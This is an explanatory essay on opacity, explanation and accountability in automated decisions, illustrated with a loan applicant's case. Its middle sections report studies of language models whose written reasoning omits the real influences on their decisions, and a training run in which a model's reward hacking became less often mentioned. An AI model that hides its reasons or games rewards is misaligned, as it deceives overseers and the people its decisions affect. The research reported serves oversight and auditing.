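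The charge of insincerity seems too broad. Two different local explanations can both be accurate, just as a hill can be steep in one place and gentle in another. The law school would mislead its students only if it presented a local approximation as the rule for everyone. The complaint about planning is stronger, because applicants often need to make changes too large for the approximation to hold.

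Both complaints apply less well to counterfactual explanations, which Babic and Cohen do not examine in detail. If the bank reruns Ana's application with an income of 34,000 and the model accepts it, the explanation is true of that model. She could still be rejected with that income if the bank retrained the model before she reapplied.

Babic and Cohen would make interpretable models the default and allow an opaque one only if there is evidence that it is more suitable. In organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept some loss of accuracy to be able to see the reasons for a decision.

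### In defence of imperfect explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's workings but argue that people can benefit from them anyway. Human experts' explanations also often fail to match the process behind their judgments, but people still rely on them.

Defenders of these explanations rely mainly on experiments. Senoner and colleagues (2024) gave radiologists an AI system for finding lung lesions in chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the images highlighted the areas that had influenced the system than when they had the black box alone. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin (2021) found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changes in the input.

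Other studies that Hatherley and colleagues cite are less encouraging. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that explanations sometimes made teams of people and machines perform worse. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not reduce people's tendency to defer to a machine, and sometimes increased it. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for models that had never been trained.

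Hatherley and colleagues respond that human explanations can also be biased or encourage overconfidence, and that designers can reduce these risks, for example by making users wait 30 seconds or record their own judgment before seeing the machine's advice. They also suggest telling users who built a system and what its makers did to avoid bias. But they concede Babic and Cohen's point that an insincere justification cannot reliably guide action.

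The success with radiologists may not carry over to people like Ana. A radiologist can look at the highlighted part of an X-ray and judge whether it contains a lesion. Ana has no independent way to check whether her address made her a better risk, so a wrong explanation could persuade her as easily as a right one.

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends such explanations more generally in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Scientists often learn about the world from models they know to be partly false. Fleisher argues that methods like LIME are idealisations of this kind, which can give people real understanding of a black box even though they work differently from it. On this view, Rudin is right that the explanation differs from the model, but the difference need not be a defect, because the explanation can leave out details that would prevent people from seeing what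 matters.

How well this defence works in lending depends on whether people know where the idealisation becomes inaccurate. Chemists can use the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between molecules, because they know it becomes inaccurate at high pressure. If the bank gave Ana a local surrogate and told her it was accurate for incomes between 28,000 and 36,000, she could use it in the same way. Without that range, she would not know whether it was still accurate for the income she hoped to reach.

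## How do the concepts apply when a language model makes the decision?

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, and then to follow instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025) report in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that recruitment platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed already use such models to assess candidates. Cofone and Strandburg count language models as algorithmic decision systems when they produce recommendations, assessments or decisions as text. LIME and SHAP use a separate program to explain a decision, but a language model can write out reasons along with its decision.

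Suppose Ana's bank replaces its formula with a language model rented from an outside provider. The bank instructs the model to act as a loan officer. Instead of filling in three boxes, Ana writes a letter saying she earns 30,000, has lived at her address for 24 months and missed one payment while in hospital. The model produces a paragraph of reasoning and recommends refusing the loan.

### From a form to a letter

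Anyone with the bank's old points card could list everything that affected Ana's score, but nobody can do that when a model reads her letter. Her spelling, her first name or the remark about the hospital might matter, and so might the bank's own instructions, because the model receives them in the same text. Karvonen and Marks tested three commercial models on simulated hiring and found little racial bias until they added a description of the employer, Meta, based on its careers page. Interview rates for Black and white candidates then differed by 6 to 9 percentage points, although the candidates were the same as before.

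The bank may also have no access to the model's weights. Many providers keep them secret and only let customers send text and receive answers. Others release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, but their weights are as inscrutable as those of any other large network. Rystrøm and colleagues note that public bodies can use open-weight models to process sensitive data where proprietary models do not allow it.

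A provider that replaces its model can cause update opacity for every customer at once. When Karvonen and Marks told models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, they had to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. An employer whose provider switched from the older model to the newer one might find that almost all its candidates were rejected, even though it had not changed its instructions.

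### Reasons that the model writes

A *chain of thought* is text in which a model works towards an answer step by step. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, and these models usually produce a "thinking" text before a separate answer for the user. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it accurately states the factors that influenced the answer. Ana's paragraph would be unfaithful if it gave the missed payment as the reason when her spelling had changed the outcome.

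There is some reason to expect a chain of thought to reflect how the model reaches its answer. The model predicts each word from the text so far, including what it has already written, so the written steps can carry a calculation forward, as jottings do in long division. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested how far answers depend on the written steps by cutting the steps short or inserting mistakes, and found that the dependence varied a lot from task to task. Karvonen and Marks suspect that it is weak in tasks like screening résumés, where a model can easily produce a plausible justification without needing the steps to reach a decision. Recommending a loan may be similar.

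*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares a model's reasoning when it gives opposite answers to the same question. For most models, the reasoning steps were highly similar and only the final attribution changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. If almost the same reasoning can lead to acceptance or refusal, most of it does not help Ana understand why she was refused.

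### Tests with planted clues

To test faithfulness, researchers can add a clue to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions relying on it. Young (2026, *Lie to Me*) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a clue and once with each of six clues that pointed to a wrong answer. One clue, for example, said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If a model chose B without this clue and C with it, Young counted the answer as influenced. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning mentioned relying on the clue.

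faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the clue ÷ all influenced answers

The overall rate was 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276). Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size made little difference, and the type of clue mattered more.

| What the clue said | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
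| Data tags on the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The table leaves out the sixth clue, a reordering of the options, which rarely influenced the models. The two lowest rates are for clues that resemble social pressure. This is a concern for lending because loan files often contain other people's opinions. If a clerk had written "looks risky to me" on Ana's application, the model might follow the clerk and attribute the refusal to her missed payment.

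The percentages depend heavily on the method. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose test Young adapted, reported acknowledgement rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit clues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, which Young accessed through an outside service. When Young tried a method that began by searching for keywords such as "professor", the rate for the expert clue rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, because reasoning can mention a professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

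Ana might see only the final answer, which usually reveals less than the thinking text. In Young's keyword search, about 87.5% of the thinking texts mentioned the clue, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases, the clue appeared in the thinking text but not in the answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%. Young calls this suppression, but answers to multiple-choice questions can leave out most of the thinking simply because they are very short. Either way, if the bank kept the thinking text and sent Ana only the answer, an auditor could learn things about her refusal that she could not.

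### Unstated reasons in loan decisions

In a real application, nobody has planted a clue, so researchers first have to work out what might influence the model. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this search:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that could affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion or tone.
2. For each factor, a language model rewrites applications in two versions that are meant to differ only in that factor.
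3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the two decisions differ. If the factor had no effect, roughly as many pairs would favour one version as the other. A statistical test shows whether the imbalance is too large to be chance.
5. They check the reasoning in those pairs. The factor counts as an *unverbalized bias* if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of them.

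Researchers tested seven models on up to 2,500 invented loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 92 extra approvals per 2,500 applications. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

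| Factor that raised approval | Models affected | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficient English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

With some of these models, Ana could lose a loan because she wrote informally and receive an explanation that discussed only her missed payment.

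The effects are small, and for about a third of those detected across all the tasks, the 95% confidence interval included zero. Rewriting an application can also change more than the intended factor. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the suggested factors for this reason, but some flawed ones may remain. They also use "bias" for any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair. To test their method, they instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors and to hide this in its reasoning. The method found 85% of these planted biases.

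The method may miss some unfaithful reasoning because it counts a factor as mentioned even when the reasoning calls it irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographic details and called them irrelevant to the loan. If one of these details did change a decision, the method would count the bias as disclosed even though the reasoning had denied it. Models' statements of principle are no more reliable than their reasoning. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), the older model GPT-3.5 said that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but its choices slightly favoured women.

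Karvonen and Marks found even less disclosure in hiring. They examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. Neither appeared as a factor in the model's reasoning.

### Training that hides the reasons

Developers might try to improve a model's reasoning by penalising objectionable passages during training. Google analysed an existing run to estimate how training affects a model's reasoning. In that run, the model sometimes engaged in *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

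Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model.

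A lender could have the same problem if it trained a model never to mention religion when discussing a loan. Religion might disappear from the model's stated reasoning but still affect its decisions.

Written reasoning can still make a decision less opaque. If Ana's paragraph refers to two missed payments, she can see that the model has misread her letter. Baker and colleagues (2025), whom Young cites, argue that reasoning can help people monitor a model even when it is not fully faithful. An auditor who finds religion cited as a reason can investigate, for instance by rerunning the application with religion removed, but learns much less if the reasoning doesn't mention religion.

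Another approach is to make the written steps produce the answer. Lyu and colleagues proposed a method, also described by Young, in which a language model translates a question into a short computer program and the computer runs it. At Ana's bank, the model could read her letter and write 2 × 30 + 0.5 × 24 − 20 × 1, and an ordinary program would then calculate the 52. Ana could check the numbers and the sum, but she still wouldn't know how the model got the numbers from her letter. The method doesn't work for open-ended judgements that nobody can turn into a program.

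### Interpretability as reverse-engineering

Other researchers study what happens inside the network. This research is called *mechanistic interpretability*, often shortened to "interpretability" in work on language models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it as producing explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes step by step and could be proved wrong.

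When a network processes Ana's letter, each neuron produces a number called an *activation*. A *feature* here is a variable that the network uses in its computation, such as whether a passage is about debt. People chose the features on Ana's card in advance, but researchers have to discover a network's features, which are usually patterns across many neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists could not see but proposed to explain what they saw. A *circuit* is a group of connected components that together perform a task. Hanna and colleagues traced one in GPT-2 when they studied how the model compares numbers.

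A pattern that appears whenever a letter mentions a missed payment might have no effect on the model's recommendation. To find out, researchers *intervene*, which means changing only that pattern while the network runs. If the recommendation changes, the pattern influences it. The researchers still may not know how the pattern affects the recommendation, or what else the pattern represents.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for an explanation. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. Suppose one program computes Ana's score as 60 + 12 = 72 and then 72 − 20 = 52, while another computes 60 − 20 = 40 and then 40 + 12 = 52. Each is a behaviourally faithful account of the other, but their intermediate values, 72 and 40, differ. Rudin objects that a second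 model can imitate the first for different reasons. Researchers can partly address this objection by comparing the steps as well as the results.

Mechanistic interpretability has not made the models it studies simulatable. Someone who understands one circuit can predict only the behaviour that depends on it, so the research might succeed for one small part of a network while the rest stays opaque.

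Interpretability research might also fail because, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, it depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases. Researchers know every weight in a network and can repeat any experiment exactly, but understanding "remains elusive". Networks may also memorise some answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, in which case researchers might not find any general method to explain.

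### An edit to a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks (Marks works at Anthropic) used an intervention to reduce bias in simulated hiring. They gave language models 111 real résumés from people in information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the name on each résumé to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

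With simple prompts, the instructions kept interview rates almost equal across groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black and female candidates. In the open-weight model Mistral Small 24B, racial bias rose from 2% to 11%. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's company description made little difference. Asking commercial models to reason step by step eliminated the bias, but the bias returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates.

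The researchers then looked for the patterns of activation that represented race and gender. For race, they ran a separate set of artificial examples through each model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, adjusted for how much each activation normally varies, gave a direction u. They calculated the midpoint b between the two groups along this direction, and changed the activations v during every later run:

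v′ = v − (p − b) × u

Here p is the position of v along u. If the average for white candidates were 8 and the average for Black candidates 2, the midpoint would be 5. A résumé at position 7 would move back by 2, and one at 3 would move forward by 2, so both would end up at 5. The researchers did the same for gender, and applied the edit in every layer and to every piece of the text.

In all four open-weight models that Karvonen and Marks edited, bias fell to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college. Without the edit, the models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks had found the direction in unrelated examples, so the edit's success with these résumés suggests that the models were inferring race from the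 college. The direction might also represent something else that distinguishes the colleges, and they acknowledge that they can't isolate race as the only cause.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, by less than half a percentage point for two of the models, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit that set the position to zero severely damaged the Gemma-3 models. Earlier work by Nguyen and Tan (2025) on smaller models had cut racial bias by only about half and transferred poorly between prompts.

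The study covered two racial groups and two genders, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. An employer that rents a proprietary model cannot make this edit itself, because the edit requires access to the model's activations.

The edited models are no more simulatable than before, since they have the same billions of weights and one additional operation. They are slightly more decomposable, because researchers can now say what one direction among thousands represents and have evidence that it affected decisions. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, this is a small part of an explanation, because it identifies a cause but does not trace the steps from a résumé to a rejection. A rejected candidate could learn from the study that race probably had less influence on the edited model, but not why the model rejected them.

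## Does transparency make decision-makers accountable?

A bank can be transparent without anyone holding it accountable. Suppose Ana's bank publishes its points card and tells her which facts gave her 52 points. She sees that one of those facts, a missed payment, belongs to another customer, and she complains. The bank ignores her, and no regulator or court will hear her case.

In a widely used definition, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Disclosure helps with some parts of this relationship more than others.

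| Part | In Ana's case | What disclosure can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The bank, and any outside supplier of its model | The names of the organisations responsible |
| Forum | A regulator, court or ombudsman | Nothing, if no such body exists |
| Explanation | How the bank arrived at the refusal | The rule, Ana's data and the model's test results |
| Justification | Why the bank may use this rule | Evidence, but not the argument itself |
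| Judgement | A finding that the refusal was right or wrong | Material to judge, but not the skill or authority to judge it |
| Consequences | A correction, compensation or a fine | Bad publicity at most |

### Seeing a system and governing it

Many people assume that those who can see into a system can also control it. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford trace this assumption back to the Enlightenment and list ten ways in which it fails. Five of them matter most for automated decisions:

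- *Power.* Exposure changes little if an organisation can live with the shame. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness, partly because it is often impossible to trace a piece of data back to its source.
- *Overload.* An organisation can hide what matters by releasing too much, as with the 30 million pages in Pasquale's example.
- *Understanding.* Google's photo app once labelled Black people as gorillas. Engineers with full access to image-recognition systems of this kind could not say exactly where such faults arose.
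- *Time.* Code and data show a system at one moment. If it keeps learning, the disclosure soon describes a system that no longer exists.
- *Burden.* Disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. Ana would have to compare lenders' formulas as if she had unlimited time and expertise.

Disclosure can also do harm, for instance by exposing vulnerable people to hostile authorities. Ananny and Crawford conclude that examiners should look at the people and institutions around the model as well as the code. At Ana's bank, those people would include the staff who handle complaints.

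These points make a convincing case that disclosure is not enough, since it cannot create a forum or give it powers. They are less convincing as evidence that accountability is possible without disclosure. Ananny and Crawford mostly offer questions for examiners, such as whether people understand a system well enough to use it at all. Computer scientists have proposed more specific methods.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

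Even if Ana has the bank's card, she can't be sure the bank used it in her case. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that full disclosure often doesn't remove this doubt. For example, officials who run a lottery by computer could publish the code but run it a thousand times and keep the result they like. The paper's main case is the lottery the United States uses to allocate certain visas.

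Kroll and colleagues aim for *procedural regularity*, which means that each person knows the organisation applied the same procedure to her as to everyone else and did not design it to disadvantage her. It requires four things:

- The organisation used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect. Otherwise it could penalise a combination of postcode, sex and month of birth that fits only Ana.
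- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random numbers that the rule uses.

Two cryptographic tools let an organisation demonstrate much of this while keeping the rule secret. The first is a *commitment*, which Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares to a sealed envelope. The bank feeds its rule and a secret random number into a standard calculation and publishes the result, which is typically 32 characters long whatever the rule's length. In practice, nobody can work out the rule from the result, and the bank cannot find a second rule that produces the same result.

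The other tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that a statement is true without telling them anything else. In a standard illustration, Ana tells a colour-blind man that one of his two balls is red and the other green, though they look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. She then says whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If she succeeds, he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Practical versions replace the balls with mathematical challenges about hidden numbers.

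Ana's bank could combine the two tools as follows:

1. Before it accepts applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its formula and threshold.
2. When Ana applies, the bank makes another commitment to the three facts about her, and gives her the means to open that envelope.
3. The bank sends her its decision with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in the first envelope refuses a person with the facts in the second.
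4. Ana runs a public program that checks the proof. If the bank had used a different rule for her, it could not have produced a valid one.
5. If a court later orders the bank to reveal the formula, the court can check it against the original commitment.

*Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* uses cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to build records of automated decisions whose integrity the public can verify.

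The proof would not show that the rule is good, since procedural regularity, as Kroll and colleagues say, does not guarantee good policy. A rule that refused everyone with a low phone battery would pass, and so would a decision based on wrong data. If the missed payment is not Ana's, the proof still correctly confirms that the bank's rule refuses a person with a missed payment. She discovers the mistake only because she can open the second envelope, and she still can't learn how many points she lost because of it. The proof therefore provides a small part of the explanation that accountability requires, and none of the justification.

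Organisations can also prove some facts about the content of a secret rule. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) show how to commit to a mechanism, such as the rules of an auction, and prove that it gives participants the right incentives without disclosing it. A bank might similarly prove that a higher income never lowers a score. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a lender's rule ignores race, but this would be weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. The London medical school's program disadvantaged ethnic minorities even though it was given no information about ethnicity.

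### Audits from outside and inside

Auditors can look for such effects by studying a system's decisions. The same method works on human decisions. Kroll and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Ian Ayres in which testers used the same strategy to negotiate for new cars, and dealers offered women and members of minorities higher prices than white men. Ayres did not need the dealers' cooperation or an account of their thinking. An outcome audit can therefore give a forum evidence to judge even when the decision-maker explains nothing.

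Kroll and colleagues regard testing software from the outside as the least powerful method available. Datta and colleagues (2015) changed the gender in simulated users' Google settings and found that this affected the job advertisements those users saw. But they could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the result would hold beyond their data.

An outsider can also miss a problem. Suppose the bank's formula again includes the extra deduction of 12 points for people who earn less than 32,000 and have missed a payment. An outside auditor starts with an applicant who earns 35,000 and has a clean record, and changes one fact at a time. The score drops by 2 points for each thousand of income removed and by 20 for a missed payment, as expected, so the extra deduction never appears. Someone with access to the code would find the deduction in a single line and know which combinations to test.

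With machine learning, the code may reveal only the training method, so auditors also need the trained model. Cofone and Strandburg cite *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. The paper distinguishes "white-box" access to a model's internals from "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation and training data.

### Records of design choices

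Even an auditor with the complete model cannot see which alternatives its developers rejected, or why. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document these choices and give others access to the documents. They argue that when people cannot judge a rule by intuition, developers can sometimes justify it by showing that they built the model with care.

Suppose the records at Ana's bank show that analysts tested a version of the card without months at address, found that it predicted repayment equally well, and kept the feature anyway. A charity for carers who have recently moved would then have a strong objection, based on facts it could not have learned from the card. Records can also justify a feature, such as the social-media data that narrowed a racial gap in Selbst and Barocas's example.

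Kroll notes that well-run software projects already produce much of this material, including requirements, design documents and tests. Tests are often the most up-to-date description of what a program should do. But he warns that popular methods of fast, iterative development leave little time to question a project's basic assumptions. He would be suspicious of any poorly documented system that significantly affects people. He compares this to medicine, where practitioners cannot foresee every outcome but must still meet a standard of care.

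Documentation addresses justification, which cryptographic proofs and outcome audits mostly leave out. But the organisation writes the record itself, and may write it with a future lawsuit in mind. A cryptographic commitment could stop the bank from rewriting the record later, but could not ensure that the bank wrote it honestly.

### Gaming and trade secrets

Organisations that refuse to disclose how a system works usually say that people would game it or that competitors would copy it. New York City officials have used both arguments to keep details of the city's school admissions lottery from parents.

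The worry about gaming is sometimes justified. If tax authorities published the signs of fraud they look for, cheats would avoid those signs. Kroll and colleagues note that adding random audits helps, because a cheat who knows the rules still can't be sure of avoiding an audit.

Cofone and Strandburg define gaming narrowly, as strategic behaviour that gets people favourable decisions they don't deserve. If Ana has another customer's missed payment removed from her file, she is correcting an error. If she finds a better-paid job, she becomes a better risk. Neither counts as gaming. They argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

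- The rule is a loose enough substitute for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns something that people can change to improve their chances.
- The change is worth its cost to them.
- The change does not make them more deserving of the favourable decision.

The rule about phone batteries meets all four conditions, since charging a phone is easy and doesn't improve a borrower's finances. Ana's income fails at least the last condition. People can't change their age or erase an earlier arrest, so a fear of gaming is a poor reason to hide how COMPAS uses age and arrest records.

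Accurate rules are usually hard to game. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, a charity wants employees who are devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering for ten hours a week, few uncommitted people will do it. Many will if the charity requires only ten hours in total, but that was never a good test of devotion. Some accurate rules are easy to game, however. Visits to a secret hideout may identify gang members almost perfectly until the gang finds out that the police are watching and moves elsewhere.

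Trade secrecy is meant to let inventors recover their costs before rivals copy their inventions. Cofone and Strandburg think this purpose rarely justifies complete secrecy about decision systems. A public agency that builds its own system has no competitors, and one that orders a custom-made system has already paid for its development. Secrecy about an ordinary product usually ends when a competitor takes it apart or invents the same thing independently. A rival lender can't take apart or reinvent a bank's model, because the decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants and only the bank has the repayment records. The model can therefore stay secret much longer than the bank needs to recover its investment.

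Disclosure can also be partial or confidential. A bank can publish its error rates and data sources without giving competitors much to copy, and a court can allow only the other side's lawyers and experts to see the formula.

### What a pattern of errors can reveal

A bank that cites gaming or trade secrets to justify secrecy may have a genuine concern, or it may be hiding careless or biased design. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) who can't easily check the agent's work. They regard public agencies as agents of the public. They regard private lenders the same way because the law gives lenders public duties, such as not discriminating. A critic could accept those duties without accepting that a bank must consider every harm its errors cause society.

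Their test has four steps:

1. *Report.* The lender publishes how its decisions are distributed across groups and its *error profile*, the rates of wrongful refusals and wrongful acceptances in each group. These figures do not reveal the formula, so neither defence of secrecy applies to them.
2. *Look for warning signs.* Examples are high rates of both errors, far more errors of one kind than the other, and large differences between groups.
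3. *Shift the burden of proof.* A warning sign creates a presumption that the design serves the lender at the public's expense. The lender can rebut it with a good reason. Criminal courts, for instance, accept more wrongful acquittals in order to avoid wrongful convictions.
4. *Disclose in stages.* If the lender has no good reason, it has to reveal more, such as its data and objectives first and the details of its model later. Sensitive details can go to an auditor, agency or court instead of the public.

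Suppose Ana's bank reports these results for 1,000 applicants from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 600 | 150 | 750 |
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Wrongful refusals | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Wrongful acceptances | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Wrong decisions, as a share of all decisions | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals among those who would repay | 5% | 12% | 6.4% |
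| Acceptances among those who would default | 25% | 4% | 20.8% |

The bank is wrong about 10% of each group, and its total numbers of wrongful refusals and acceptances are almost equal. But it refuses 12% of the good borrowers in Group B and only 5% in Group A. It also accepts 25% of the bad borrowers in Group A and only 4% in Group B. Cofone and Strandburg call this a *disparate asymmetry* and see the same pattern in ProPublica's findings on COMPAS.

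The bank would have to justify the difference. It might reply that it has fewer records of borrowers from Group B, and a regulator could then ask what it would cost to collect more. If the bank refused to reveal its formula for fear that applicants would game it, the table would weaken its case, because a lender that already accepts a quarter of Group A's bad borrowers does not seem very worried about undeserved loans.

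The strength of the trade-secret and gaming defences also depends on the model's error rates. If both error rates are low for every group, Cofone and Strandburg find a trade-secret claim most plausible, because the model probably took real investment, and they consider gaming unlikely. If both rates are high, they see little reason to protect the model on either ground. Models of middling quality are the hardest cases, and Cofone and Strandburg concede that a secret rule that people could game is sometimes the best one available.

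The test depends on figures that a lender may not have. Ana's bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can only estimate the wrongful refusals. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a bank can use test data or review a sample of cases more thoroughly, and that failing to produce any error profile is a warning sign. The bank can calculate acceptance rates without such estimates. In the example, it accepts 77.5% of Group A and 67% of Group B, although 75% of each group would repay.

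Regulators would also need firmer definitions. Cofone and Strandburg leave the line between high and low quality to experts and politics, and they sometimes use their own terms inconsistently. They define a "positive" decision as one that benefits its subject, but then call false alarms from the crime-prediction program PredPol "false positives". By their definition, these would be false negatives. Two companies that read the rules differently could report the same errors under opposite headings.

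### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

If a loan officer had refused Ana a loan, few people would demand a record of the officer's brain activity. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. People justify their actions by referring to beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should work at a similar level rather than describe a system's internal architecture.

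Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that people should require more transparency from algorithms than from humans in some kinds of situation. They apply this double standard to automated transport.

Lenders also have practical reasons to hold machines to a higher standard than people. People understand one another's reasons partly because they have similar minds, while a network can fail in ways that no loan officer would. A bank may also use one model for every applicant, so a single hidden flaw affects them all. Machines can also meet standards that people can't. Kroll and colleagues note that an organisation can declare a computer's rule in advance and later verify that it was followed, whereas human biases are hard to find and remove.

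Kroll's later article is closer to the view of Zerilli and colleagues. It argues that as long as a system's makers have validated it carefully, people often don't need to understand its exact mechanism, just as they don't understand how humans decide.

Comparing the machine with the loan officer leaves out the people who chose the machine. Cofone and Strandburg argue that automation moves discretion from the staff who handle individual cases to those who design or buy the system. At Amazon, one decision to train a program on the results of past hiring replaced biased decisions by many people. The managers who make such a choice are human, so a forum can require reasons from them under the ordinary standard. The double standard mainly affects whether the forum may also demand access to the model.

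### Opacity under supervision

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, propose that society should accept some opacity and govern it. Their framework, LoBOX (short for "Lack of Belief: Opacity and eXplainability"), has three stages:

1. *Reduce accidental opacity.* This is opacity that better communication could remove. In their example, a welfare agency sends out automated refusals without reasons. After an audit, it adds specific reasons, references to the rules and a way to appeal.
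2. *Bound irreducible opacity.* When even experts can't follow a model, organisations limit its use and give each person an explanation suited to their role. A hospital might bar a lung-scan system from making diagnoses on its own, record each decision, and let patients consult a human expert.
3. *Delegate trust.* People rely on audits, review boards and certification for whatever they still can't understand, much as they trust vaccines without knowing the biochemistry.

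The organisation then repeats the process as the technology and people's expectations change. On this view, honest, well-supervised opacity is "an institutional achievement".

The first stage is hard to object to, and it would give Ana the forum she lacked when the bank ignored her complaint. But the first two stages are harder to tell apart than the framework suggests. Herrera and Calderón associate accidental opacity with ignorance of how training shaped a model. Søgaard's analysis suggests that training in many small steps can cause this kind of opacity even in a tiny network, and better communication would not always remove it.

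The third stage depends on trustworthy institutions. People trust vaccines partly because regulators require trials and can withdraw a product. An auditor who depends on the bank for future work has a reason to overlook its mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg warn that every intermediary can create a new principal-agent problem. They recommend paying attention to how auditors are funded, and suggest that representatives of affected groups should perhaps owe those groups a legal duty of loyalty.

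## What do laws on automated decisions require to be disclosed or explained?

In the earlier example, Ana's complaint about another customer's missed payment failed because no regulator or court would hear it. Several laws now give people like her a right to information about automated decisions, and a body that can enforce it. The laws differ in what the information must be about.

| What the duty concerns | Examples | Opacity it reduces |
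|---|---|---|
| The existence of a system | EU data protection law, Illinois employment law | Ignorance that a computer was involved |
| The system's logic | EU data protection law, California's privacy regulations | Secrecy, and lack of skill if the explanation must be in plain language |
| The reasons for one decision | US credit law, Minnesota's privacy law, the EU's AI Act | The decision subject's ignorance of which facts counted |
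| The design of the model | The EU's AI Act | Ignorance, in the organisation that uses the model, of what its outputs mean |
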